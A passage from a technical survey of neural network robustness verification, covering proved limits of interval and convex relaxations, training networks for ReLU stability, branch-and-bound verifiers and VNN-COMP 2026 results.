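The five networks are much smaller than that one, with fewer than 10,000 neurons and only three hidden layers. Chiu and colleagues applied the tilted sets only to the first layer, where the description is exact, so the results show how much a poor fit at that layer can loosen the bounds, but not whether the fit stays good through many layers. The advantage over the older methods grew with the radius, even though larger radii make more neurons unstable.

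## What has been proved about the limits of these methods

Most of the loose bounds so far came from a particular network and method, so a different network or method might have avoided them. Many networks compute the same function, and some are much easier to bound than others. Perhaps every function can be computed by some network that a verifier can bound exactly, or perhaps a tighter relaxation would work on every network.

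Researchers have proved limits for intervals, single-neuron relaxations and multi-neuron relaxations. Some of these theorems hold for every network that computes a given function. Others show only that a network with loose bounds exists, and do not establish how common such networks are in practice.

### Three points that intervals cannot fully certify

One proved limit concerns a classifier with one input x that should output a negative number at x = −2, a positive number at 0 and a negative number at 2. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so an ideal classifier keeps the sign of each output under every change to x smaller than 1. Many networks do this, but Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for every ReLU network, whatever its depth, width or layout, there is a radius below 1 at which IBP fails to verify the sign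 for at least one of the three points.

The simplest network for the task is

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which equals 1 − |x|. If x lies between −r and r, the true minimum of f is 1 − r, which is positive for every r below 1. IBP gives both ReLUs the interval [0, r] and returns a lower bound of 1 − 2r, so its proof fails from r = 0.5 onwards.

This failure also illustrates the general proof. A continuous function that is positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside must be zero at both −1 and 1. These two inputs give the same output, so their values have to merge somewhere in the network. In the example, the hidden neurons have the values (0, 1) at x = −1 and (1, 0) at x = 1, and the last layer merges them by adding. The point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), also gives an output of 0. No input produces this point, but the IBP box contains it once r reaches 0.5. Mirman and colleagues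 go through the operations that make up a ReLU network and show that, in every such network, some interval strictly inside [−1, 1] has IBP bounds that include 0.

Other weights can postpone the failure. Take

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x − t)/(1 − t) − ReLU(−x − t)/(1 − t)

for some t between 0 and 1. This network is also positive exactly when x is between −1 and 1, but it stays flat at 1 until |x| reaches t and then drops steeply. IBP proves the middle answer for every radius below (1 + t)/2. With t = 0.9 the limit is 0.95, and with t = 0.99 it is 0.995, at the price of weights of 10 and 100. The limit can come as close to 1 as we like but never reaches it.

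### Why intervals can still approximate every function

An earlier theorem seems to contradict this one. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that ReLU networks with tight IBP bounds can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region. For any such function and any error δ > 0, there is a single network whose IBP bounds on every box in the region are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on that box.

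Both theorems can be true because the earlier one allows an error δ. In the three-point problem, the true minimum of f over the middle interval shrinks to zero as the radius approaches 1, so any fixed δ exceeds that minimum once the radius is close enough to 1, and the proof can then fail. A smaller δ needs a different network, for which the proof fails at a slightly larger radius.

The construction cuts the function into horizontal slices of height δ/2. Each slice is a subnetwork that outputs 1 where the function is clearly above the slice's level and 0 where it is clearly below. The network multiplies each slice's output by δ/2 and adds the results. On a given box, the slices well below the function's minimum are exactly 1 and those well above its maximum are exactly 0. Every slice in between actually ranges from 0 to 1. Because these slices all have positive weights, and all reach 0 near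 the function's minimum and 1 near its maximum, IBP loses no correlations when it adds them. Only about three slices at each end can add error.

IBP must also bound each slice tightly. One way is to lay a fine grid over the input region and add a subnetwork for every grid-aligned box, large or small, on which the function is above the slice's level. Each subnetwork outputs roughly 1 inside its box and 0 outside, and the slice caps their sum at 1. Any input box on which the function stays well above the level fits inside one of these boxes, whose subnetwork guarantees an output of 1.

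Such a network is enormous. With only two cells along each of the 784 pixel axes of a digit image, the grid has 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) give a smaller construction that also works for other activation functions, such as sigmoid and tanh, but they prove that no efficient construction exists. This result is closely related to the hardness of verification. If a fast method could turn any network into an equivalent one with accurate interval bounds, a verifier could settle hard problems by converting the network and running IBP.

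The approximation theorem therefore guarantees that a suitable network exists for each function, but not that it has a practical size or that training would find it. The three-point theorem covers all networks, but the radii it rules out can form an arbitrarily thin band. Mirman and colleagues offer their results as an explanation for the poor performance of certified classifiers in 2021, when the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60.5% and the best ordinary accuracy was above 95%. The three-point theorem alone can't explain a gap of that size.

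### Why one hidden layer is not enough

Mirman and colleagues also prove a limit that does not require a radius close to 1. In their setup, points lie on a line, 2 apart, with alternating labels 1 and −1, and the network must output exactly these labels at the points. For a radius α of at most 1, IBP cannot prove all the answers for any network with a single hidden layer, however wide, once there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points. Nine points are enough at a radius of 0.5, and 25 are enough at a radius of 0.1.

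IBP fails here because it discards the correlations between neurons. To go from 1 to −1 and back, the function has to alternate between falling and rising. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron bends the function once and then stays on for all inputs further out in the same direction, so the neurons that made the earlier turns are still on at the later points. Their slopes mostly cancel there, but IBP adds their absolute values. With ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, these absolute slopes total more than 2/α at one end of the line, and IBP's interval around that end point becomes too wide to exclude zero.

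A network with one hidden layer can robustly classify any set of labelled points on a line. Mirman and colleagues construct such a network by adding a tent-shaped function for each point, each made of three ReLUs, but IBP can't prove that the network is robust. For any fixed radius below 1, there is a deeper network that IBP can prove robust. According to Mirman and colleagues, two hidden layers are enough for the construction of Wang and colleagues.

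### Functions that single-neuron relaxations bound exactly

Sloping lines remove some of these limits. Take |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −r and r. IBP returns an upper bound of 2r, but the triangle relaxation gives

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ (x + r)/2 + (−x + r)/2 = r,

which is exact.

In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied which continuous piecewise linear functions, the class that ReLU networks compute, each relaxation can bound exactly. A function qualifies if at least one finite ReLU network computes it and the relaxation gives exact bounds for that network on every input box. The results for functions of a single input are as follows.

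| Relaxation | Every monotone function | Every convex function | Every piecewise linear function |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly with lower slope always 0, or always 1 | yes | yes | left open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | left open |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes |

IBP handles monotone functions because they can be written as sums of steps that all go in the same direction. Each step uses two ReLUs in a row, one to cut off values below the step and one to cut off values above it. IBP fails on |x|, as it does on the three points, because two inputs share an output.

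The triangle handles convex functions because a convex function of one input is a straight line plus positive multiples of ReLUs. On any interval, the best upper line for a convex function joins the two ends of its graph. If we add the upper lines of all the ReLUs, we get the line that joins the ends of the whole function's graph, so bounding each ReLU separately does not loosen the bound.

A tighter relaxation also depends less on which network is used to represent a function. Each bend in a convex function can come from a ReLU that opens to the left or to the right, so a function with ten bends can be written as 2¹⁰ = 1,024 networks of this form. The triangle relaxation is exact on all of them, while DeepPoly with lower slopes fixed at 0 is exact on only one network of its kind. Baader and colleagues suggest that more good networks might therefore be available when training with tighter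 relaxations.

### The maximum of two numbers

With two inputs, the triangle relaxation already fails on one of the simplest functions there is,

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the difference x − y lies between −1 and 1. The upper line for the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2, and adding y gives

max(x, y) ≤ (x + y + 1)/2.

At x = y = 1 this bound is 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. The ReLU's input there is 0, where the relaxation gap is largest. The relaxation uses only the difference x − y, so it does not account for the output already being at its maximum when both inputs are 1.

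The failure is surprising because max never decreases when an input grows, so its exact range over a box runs from its value where all inputs are smallest to its value where all are largest.

Writing the function symmetrically, as (x + y)/2 + ReLU(x − y)/2 + ReLU(y − x)/2, still gives an upper bound of 1.5. An extra layer can make the bounds exact on one particular box. If h is the output of the first version, then 1 − ReLU(1 − h) is the same function on the unit square, and its triangle bounds there are exactly [0, 1] because the extra ReLU caps the output at 1. But on the smaller square where x and y lie between 0 and 0.5, the cap has no effect, and the upper bound is 0.75 when the true maximum is 0.5.

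Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for max has exact triangle bounds on every box. Their proof uses a small square around a point on the diagonal x = y, chosen so that every neuron is either stable in the square or switches exactly on the diagonal. Such a square exists because a finite network has finitely many neurons, so the lines along which they switch cross the diagonal at finitely many points, apart from lines that run along it.

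Within this square, every unstable neuron has its only bend at x − y = 0. Sums of such ReLUs, and ReLUs of such sums, again have a single bend at the same place. Baader and colleagues show that replacing them layer by layer with one ReLU never loosens the triangle bounds. Whatever the original network looked like, the result has the form

b + w₁x + w₂y + α·ReLU(x − y),

and the only function of this form that equals max is y + ReLU(x − y). Its upper bound is too high by half the side of the square. The original network's bound can't be any tighter, so it isn't exact there either.

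This theorem applies to every network that computes one particular function, and it rules out exact bounds but not close ones. The triangle relaxation is at least as tight as IBP, so the construction with slices also lets it bound max to within any chosen error.

### Bounding a neuron together with its inputs

The theorem for max applies to relaxations that enclose the ReLU's graph as a function of its pre-activation alone. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, also treat neurons one at a time, but they enclose the neuron's output as a function of all the values that enter it. In the example, this adds two upper bounds,

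ReLU(x − y) ≤ x and ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y.

Both hold on the whole unit square. Adding y to the second gives max(x, y) ≤ 1, which is exact.

For a neuron with n incoming values, the triangle's upper bound can exceed this tighter one by an amount proportional to n. But the tighter bound can need up to about 5 × 10³⁰ inequalities for a neuron with 100 incoming values. A verifier doesn't have to list them all, because Tjandraatmadja and colleagues give a procedure that takes time proportional to n to find the most useful inequality at a given point. They built two verifiers on this procedure, a fast one based on back-substitution and a slower one that solves linear programs.

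They tested both on the first 1,000 test images for several networks, skipping any that the network misclassified. The table shows the number of images verified for two fully connected digit classifiers and a convolutional network for CIFAR-10.

| Method | 6 layers of 100, radius 0.026 | 9 layers of 200, radius 0.015 | CIFAR-10, radius 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 259 | 359 |
| Triangle, solved as a linear program | 201 | 307 | 373 |
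| New inequalities, fast version | 279 | 392 | 390 |
| New inequalities, linear programs | 429 | 528 | 398 |
| Limit from attacks | 842 | 911 | 482 |

On the nine-layer network, the fast version, which uses one well-chosen inequality per neuron, took 57 seconds per image. Solving the triangle relaxation exactly took 47 minutes and verified fewer images. Even the best method verified only about half of the images that resisted attack on the two digit classifiers.

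### The convex relaxation barrier in practice

Salman and colleagues set out to measure how much precision the triangle relaxation loses on ordinary trained networks, which the theorem for max does not establish. Fast methods such as Fast-Lin and CROWN simplify the triangle relaxation further, so some of their looseness could come from these shortcuts. To avoid them, Salman and colleagues computed the best bounds the triangle relaxation allows by solving linear programs for the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then for the final margins. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time.

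Several verifiers solve the dual problem, which turns a minimization into a related maximization. "A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" proves that, for ReLU and most other common activation functions, the best possible dual bound equals the best bound from layer-by-layer relaxation. Solving the dual therefore does not avoid the limit on layer-by-layer relaxation, which the paper calls the convex relaxation barrier.

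The table gives results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either as they are or after some change within the radius. An exact solver computed this error with a limit of one hour per problem, and where it ran out of time only a range is known. The other two columns give the upper bounds on this error that the relaxations could prove, so lower values are better. The fast method, from Wong and Kolter, is a form of back-substitution.

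| Training and radius | Robust error from exact solver | Best triangle bound | Fast method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 0.02 | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Attack-trained, 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Trained on relaxation bounds, 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| Trained on relaxation bounds, 0.3 | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

Solving the relaxation exactly closed between 35% and 40% of the gap between the fast method and the true error for the normally trained network, and between 18% and 26% for the attack-trained network. Most of the looseness therefore came from the triangle relaxation itself and not from the fast method's shortcuts. In the last row, by contrast, the best triangle bound closed 95% of the gap, although a classifier with a robust error of 60% is of little use.

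A second experiment used ten images per dataset to compare the largest radius each method could certify with the smallest harmful change an attack could find. For digit classifiers trained normally or against attacks, the attack's change was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radius. For those trained on relaxation bounds, it was less than 1.5 times as large. On CIFAR-10, the factor was between 1.5 and 2 for all networks. Part of these gaps may be due to the attack, which can miss the smallest harmful change.

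These measurements cover typical networks, including randomly initialized ones, for which Salman and colleagues report similar gaps. They are evidence, not proof, and the exact comparison covers only small networks that classify digits. In deeper networks, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also found that solving the triangle relaxation exactly helped far less than tightening it.

### Multi-neuron relaxations fail across layers

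Suppose two neurons in the same layer both compute ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, and the network outputs their difference, which is always 0. The triangle relaxation gives the bounds [−0.5, 0.5], because at x = 0 it allows one neuron to output 0.5 while the other outputs 0. A multi-neuron relaxation can add the constraint that the two neurons' outputs are equal, which gives exactly 0.

If we move one of the two copies to the next layer, however, even the best layer-by-layer relaxation fails. Let the first layer compute

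p = ReLU(x + 1) and q = ReLU(x),

and let the second layer compute q − ReLU(p − 1). Since p = x + 1 on this interval, the output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) = 0 as before. As x runs from −1 to 1, the point (p, q) moves straight from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then turns towards (2, 1). A convex set that contains this bent path must also contain the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), and so the point (1, 0.5). At this point the second layer outputs 0.5. The best layer-by-layer relaxation returns [0, 0.5].

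Linking more neurons within a layer cannot remove the extra point, because every convex relaxation of the first layer must include it. The second layer's constraints cannot remove it either, because they must hold for every point that the first layer's relaxation allows.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, turn this observation into a general theorem. They consider the most precise layer-by-layer relaxation possible, which encloses each layer's inputs and outputs in the smallest convex set that contains them all. For every input region with more than one point and every number T, they construct a network whose lower bound is too low by at least T. After the same first layer as above, it computes

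2T|p − 1| + 2T|q − 0.5|,

with two ReLUs for each absolute value. This is 0 at the unreachable point (1, 0.5) but at least T everywhere on the bent path. The true minimum is T, while the computed lower bound is at most 0.

A large T alone is little evidence that the bounds are loose, because it also widens the network's true range, which runs from T to 3T. Mao, Zhang and Vechev therefore prove a second version, in which the computed interval is at least T times as wide as the true one. The network with the delayed copy is an extreme case, since its true range has width 0.

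Some verifiers use constraints that span several layers. A relaxation that treats all four steps of the delayed-copy network's hidden layers and its output together recovers the exact answer of 0. But if a deeper network has many layers that do nothing between the layer that creates the bent path and the layer that uses it, no constraint reaches across them, and only the convex set gets through. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that this defeats any relaxation that covers a fixed fraction of the layers, if that fraction is below 100%. For a relaxation that covers 90% of the layers at a time, their formula turns a network of five layers into one of 60 (counting affine and ReLU layers separately), of which 55 do nothing. Similar results hold for sigmoid and tanh networks. Mao, Zhang and Vechev have formalized all their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

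These are worst-case results. They show that each relaxation gives loose bounds on some network, but not how often trained networks contain the structures responsible or how large the error usually is. The known average-case rates, such as the exponential loss of tightness with depth, are for IBP on untrained networks.

### What restores exactness

Mao, Zhang and Vechev also prove that every network has an equivalent version on which the best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. If the true outputs on the region lie between m and n, they append a small subnetwork that computes

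m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n)

from the original output y. It leaves every value between m and n unchanged and clips all others to that range. The difference between the two ReLUs always lies between 0 and n − m, and a multi-neuron relaxation can include this as a constraint. However loose the bounds on y are, the final bounds are m and n. The method has no direct practical use, as they acknowledge, because it requires the exact bounds in advance.

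They present this as an ability that single-neuron relaxations lack, but the comparison mixes two standards. Their theorem concerns one fixed input region, whereas the impossibility theorem of Baader and colleagues requires exact bounds on every box. On a fixed region, even IBP is exact if the two ReLUs come one after the other,

n − ReLU(n − m − ReLU(y − m)),

which is the same pattern that Baader and colleagues use for their steps. The inner ReLU cuts off everything below m and the outer one everything above n.

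Multi-neuron relaxations can still be exact where the triangle relaxation cannot. They give exact bounds on every box for the network y + ReLU(x − y), which computes max(x, y), while no network computing this function has exact bounds on every box under the triangle relaxation. Mao, Zhang and Vechev extend the example to the maximum of d numbers between 0 and 1 by taking the maximum of two at a time. Bounding one neuron per layer jointly with all the values that enter the layer is enough for exact bounds, much as Tjandraatmadja and colleagues do.

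The bounds also become exact again if the verifier divides the input region into suitable pieces. In the delayed-copy network, cutting the interval at x = 0 turns the bent path into two straight ones, and the bounds on both halves are exact. In general, the best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact on any piece whose reachable set is convex after every layer. Splitting unstable neurons into cases always produces such pieces eventually, though their number can double with each split.

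## Training networks to have fewer unstable neurons

A verifier that splits U unstable neurons into cases may have to check 2ᵁ combinations, so having ten fewer unstable neurons can divide the worst-case number by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The total number of neurons matters less. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all unstable.

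Some researchers have trained networks to have fewer unstable neurons. Others leave the network unchanged and look for neurons that become stable during verification.

### Branch-and-bound

Most exact verifiers use branch-and-bound to avoid going through every case, as Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole input region. If this doesn't prove the claim, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two subproblems, one where the neuron's pre-activation is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. That neuron's ReLU is linear in both, so it needs no relaxation lines and its gap disappears. The verifier bounds each subproblem, drops the ones it has proved and splits the others again.

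In the two-neuron example, suppose we want to prove that the score difference d stays above 2. The true minimum is 3, but CROWN's lower bound is only 0.83. We can split on the second neuron:

- If it is off, d = ReLU(z₁) + 4, which is at least 4.
- If it is on, ReLU(z₂) = z₂. Using z₁ as the lower line for the first neuron gives d ≥ z₁ − z₂ + 4 = −4x₁ − 6x₂ + 17, which is at least 3 on the box.

The lower of these two bounds is 3, which is the true minimum. The verifier does not have to split the first neuron, so it needs two cases instead of four.

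The bound depends on which neuron we split. If we split the first neuron instead, the bound stays at 0.83 in the case where that neuron is on, because CROWN's lower line for it is already z₁. In that case, all the error comes from the upper line for the second neuron.

### A loss that rewards stability

Xiao and colleagues trained image classifiers against attacks and added a term to the training loss for every ReLU:

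−tanh(1 + u·l).

Here l and u are the bounds on the neuron's pre-activation, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The product u·l is negative for an unstable neuron and positive for a neuron that is clearly stable. The term is therefore close to 1 if the interval extends far on both sides of zero, and close to −1 if the whole interval is far from zero. The number of unstable neurons would not work as a loss because it doesn't change when a bound moves slightly, so it would provide no gradient for training.

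The derivative of the loss with respect to l is −u(1 − tanh²(1 + u·l)), and the derivative with respect to u is −l(1 − tanh²(1 + u·l)). The table shows the magnitudes of both derivatives for some intervals.

| Interval [l, u] | Loss term | Push on l | Push on u |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−5, 5] | 1.00 | almost none | almost none |
| [−0.5, 2] | 0 | 2 upwards | 0.5 downwards |
| [−0.1, 2] | −0.66 | 1.1 upwards | 0.06 downwards |
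| [0.5, 2] | −0.96 | 0.14 upwards | 0.04 upwards |

The loss pushes harder on the end of the interval nearer to zero, so [−0.5, 2] tends to become always on and its mirror image [−2, 0.5] always off. The loss is symmetric between the two states. Once a neuron is stable, the push moves its interval further from zero and then fades.

The push also fades for neurons that are very unstable. For the interval [−5, 5], it is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, too small to have any effect. The loss can therefore stabilize neurons with fairly narrow intervals, but it does almost nothing for neurons whose bounds are already very wide, as IBP's bounds are in a deep untrained network.

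Xiao and colleagues computed l and u with either IBP or a tighter variant, which substitutes the formulas of always-on neurons into the next layer so that some terms cancel, as in back-substitution. In the third layer of their digit classifiers, IBP overestimated the number of unstable neurons by 128.5%, and the variant by less than 36.8%.

### What the stability loss achieved

Xiao and colleagues mainly used small convolutional networks, with about 4,800 ReLUs in the version for handwritten digits. At a radius of 0.1, training with a strong weight on the stability loss left 16% as many unstable ReLUs as training without that loss. An exact verifier then ran 65 times faster, and accuracy on test images fell by 1.00 percentage point. With weights on this loss that lowered accuracy by less than half a point, verification was 4 to 13 times faster for digit classifiers and 1.6 to 3.7 times faster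 for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

A 65-fold speedup is about 2⁶, which is the reduction in worst-case running time from eliminating only six unstable neurons. Branch-and-bound had evidently been avoiding most of the possible cases already, so 2ᵁ is a poor predictor of actual running time.

The next table compares networks trained without and with the stability loss. "Proved" is the share of test images for which the verifier proved robustness within 120 seconds, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit on this share.

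| Data and radius | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 98.94% → 98.68% | 95.12% → 95.13% | 91.58% → 94.33% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 97.75% → 97.33% | 91.64% → 92.05% | 77.99% → 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64% → 61.12% | 51.58% → 49.92% | 45.53% → 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69% → 40.45% | 31.28% → 26.78% | 7.09% → 20.27% |

On digits, the loss reduced accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, accuracy fell by ten percentage points and the network became easier to attack. However, the verifier proved almost three times as many images robust because it ran out of time less often. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust classifier for CIFAR-10 may need more unstable ReLUs.

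For digits at a radius of 0.3, a larger network raised accuracy under attack from 92.05% to 93.25%, but the verifier proved robustness for only 59.60% of the images it tried, down from 80.68%. The larger network had more neurons, and it had to be trained with plain IBP bounds because the tighter variant needed too much memory.

### Pruning weights and ReLUs

Simpler changes made a much larger difference than the stability loss. Xiao and colleagues started with a digit classifier trained against attacks at a radius of 0.1 and added one change at a time. The first row covers only 100 images, with a time limit of one hour per image instead of two minutes.

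| Training | Accuracy | Proved | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against attacks only | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| + penalty on the absolute values of weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| + removing small weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 s |
| + replacing some ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |

The penalty drives many weights towards zero, and the next step sets all weights smaller than 0.001 to exactly zero. Xiao and colleagues attribute the speedup to the verifier's linear programs, which have fewer variables when more weights are zero.

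Sparse weights should also make neurons more stable. In the first layer of an untrained network, a neuron's chance of being unstable depends on the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, as in Tang's analysis. If k weights have the same size and the rest are zero, this ratio is √k. Reducing the number of nonzero weights from 784 to 49 therefore lowers the ratio from 28 to 7. At a radius of 0.01, the share of unstable neurons falls from about 22% to 6%.

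The last step replaces ReLUs that rarely switch. If a ReLU is on for fewer than 10% of the training images, Xiao and colleagues replace it with zero. If it is off for fewer than 10%, they replace it with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Both replacements are linear, so these neurons never need splitting. However, the new network can give different outputs on some inputs, so proofs about it do not carry over to the old one.

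### Always on or always off

Always-on and always-off neurons are equally easy for an exact verifier, but they affect the network differently. An always-on neuron still passes its input to the next layer. If every neuron in a layer is always on, the layer is affine and could be merged with the next one, so the network loses a layer of depth. An always-off neuron contributes nothing and could be deleted.

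Stability around individual images is a weaker condition than stability on all inputs. A neuron can be on throughout the box around one image and off throughout the box around another, with its bend somewhere between them. In principle, a network could have no unstable neurons around any of its training images and still compute a complicated function. This becomes harder as the boxes grow, because less space remains between them for the bends. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops more at radius 8/255 than at 2/255, which fits this explanation.

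Always-on and always-off neurons also affect interval bounds differently. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation interval is [−1, 3], so its output interval is [0, 3]. Raising the bias by 1 makes the neuron always on but widens its output interval to [0, 4]. Lowering the bias by 3 makes it always off, and its output is exactly 0. IBP training therefore favours off neurons, and Shi and colleagues warn that too many of them reduce the network's capacity.

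Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Lee and others which found that the stability loss does not improve certified training. Turning an unstable neuron into an always-on one leaves an exact verifier one fewer case to check and removes a gap in CROWN's relaxation, but it does not tighten the IBP bounds that certified training often uses. This may help explain why the loss did not become part of certified training.

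Interval-based training already outperformed the stability loss on CIFAR-10 in 2018. In the comparison by Xiao and colleagues, a network that Mirman, Gehr and Vechev had trained on interval bounds had 54.2% accuracy and 35.2% certified accuracy, compared with about 40% and 20% for the stability loss. The interval-based network was tested on only 500 images and at a slightly smaller radius (7.65/255 instead of 8/255), but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

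Researchers have continued to train networks for stability to help exact verifiers. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) proposes a method that encourages neurons to behave consistently on similar inputs. On one network at a radius of 0.3, more than half the neurons were stable, while rival training methods left almost none stable. Accuracy under a 100-step attack was similar to that of networks trained against attacks. Verification was usually faster too, but in this case the verifier finished sooner on a network trained against attacks because it quickly found counterexamples to many of the claims.

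### Finding stable neurons during the search

A verifier can also make neurons stable without changing the network, because splitting one neuron can stabilize others. In the two-neuron example, suppose the second neuron is on, so that 5x₁ − x₂ ≥ 7. Since x₂ is at least −2, x₁ must be at least 1. Narrowing the range of x₁ from [−1, 2] to [1, 2] shrinks the interval for z₁ from [−2, 22] to [0, 22]. The first neuron is now always on, so a single split makes both neurons stable in this case.

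*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriStable, a verifier that searches for stable neurons after each split and uses linear programming to tighten neuron bounds. In a small example with four unstable neurons, this tightening changed one neuron's interval from [−0.16, 0.9] to [0, 0.9] before any splitting. That left three unstable neurons and halved the number of possible cases from 16 to 8.

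VeriStable solved 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT, the verifier it builds on. Stability detection accounts for only some of this gain, because VeriStable also works on several subproblems in parallel and restarts searches that are going badly. Duong and colleagues stress that their method verifies the original network, unlike methods that retrain it or replace its neurons.

The box-shrinking step in the example comes from Zhou and colleagues' Clip-and-Verify method. Shrinking the box takes only a simple formula for each input. The verifier can then reuse the linear functions it has already computed for the hidden neurons and take their minimum and maximum over the smaller box. On the network where a full recomputation takes about 10 seconds per subproblem, this takes 0.3 seconds.

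A slower version applies the constraint to each neuron directly. Here it raises the lower bound on z₁ from 0 to 0.6, because z₁ reaches 0 only at (1, 1), where the second neuron is off. Zhou and colleagues solve these small problems on a graphics processor in 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for a general-purpose solver. The winning team said that Clip-and-Verify cut the team's running time by more than half on claims about the stability of controllers, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

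A verifier can also reuse results from subproblems it has already proved. Suppose it has proved the claim for all inputs where neurons A and B are both off. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them on, and the verifier can add this constraint to other subproblems, even if it has not split A or B there. BICCOS, the verifier by Zhou, Brix and colleagues, also checks whether a proof still works with fewer fixed neurons. If fixing A alone is enough, the resulting constraint rules out twice as many on/off patterns.

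Reusing whole proofs is harder. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers that run many related checks on one image, such as whether changing any few pixels could alter the network's output. A verifier can prove the claim once for a large box of hidden-layer values, then skip the remaining layers for every check whose own box fits inside. But any neuron that is unstable for one of these checks is also unstable in the large box. If different checks make different neurons unstable, the large box becomes too loose to prove the claim. The paper's improved method avoids reuse where it is unlikely to help, and was on average 1.13 times as fast as the previous method.

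### The 2026 verification competition

Results from the annual VNN-COMP competition show how well these techniques work together. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 verifiers on networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines back-substitution with branch-and-bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108.

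One entrant, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, but it never splits a problem. The table compares its proofs with the winner's to estimate how much splitting contributes.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Questions | Settled by the best verifier | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Proofs by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 139 | 54 |
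| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% | 127 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 89% | 139 | 0 |
| Networks with added unstable neurons | 13,000–625,000 | 120 | 100% | 96 | 28 |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and the makers of the two photograph benchmarks had removed the questions that CROWN alone could settle. Still, verification of the collision avoidance networks has improved greatly. The original verification took between seconds and days per question, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled every question within a limit of about two minutes per question.

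A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. One benchmark concerns the stability of a small drone's controller and uses a network with only 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 of the claims that hold, and no other verifier proved any. By contrast, some of the questions about the network with 138 million parameters allow only a single pixel to change.

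The benchmark in the last row of the table, Relusplitter, tests the effect of instability directly. Its makers take an existing network and rewrite stable neurons so that the new network computes the same function with more unstable ones. One possible rewrite starts with a neuron whose pre-activation z lies between 2 and 4, so that its ReLU outputs z. Replacing this output with

3 + ReLU(z − 3) − ReLU(3 − z)

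leaves the function unchanged, but both new ReLUs have the interval [−1, 1]. The top two verifiers settled all 120 questions, which include some about the original networks. Others settled far fewer, and one settled only 27.5%.

Networks with certified training were harder still. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed this benchmark, first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It ran out of time on 2,994 (about 5%). He then selected 60 questions for the competition, most of which had taken more than 100 seconds or had not finished. The best verifier answered 63.3% of these.

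The timeouts depended strongly on the radius and, at small radii, on network width. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, widening the network raised ordinary accuracy from 83.54% to 85.37%, but it also raised the share of timeouts from 6.58% to 14.33% and lowered certified accuracy from 66.04% to 60.28%. At a radius of 8/255, only about 1.3% of questions timed out at either width, but ordinary accuracy was below 58%.

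## Training on interval bounds: tighter networks at a cost in accuracy

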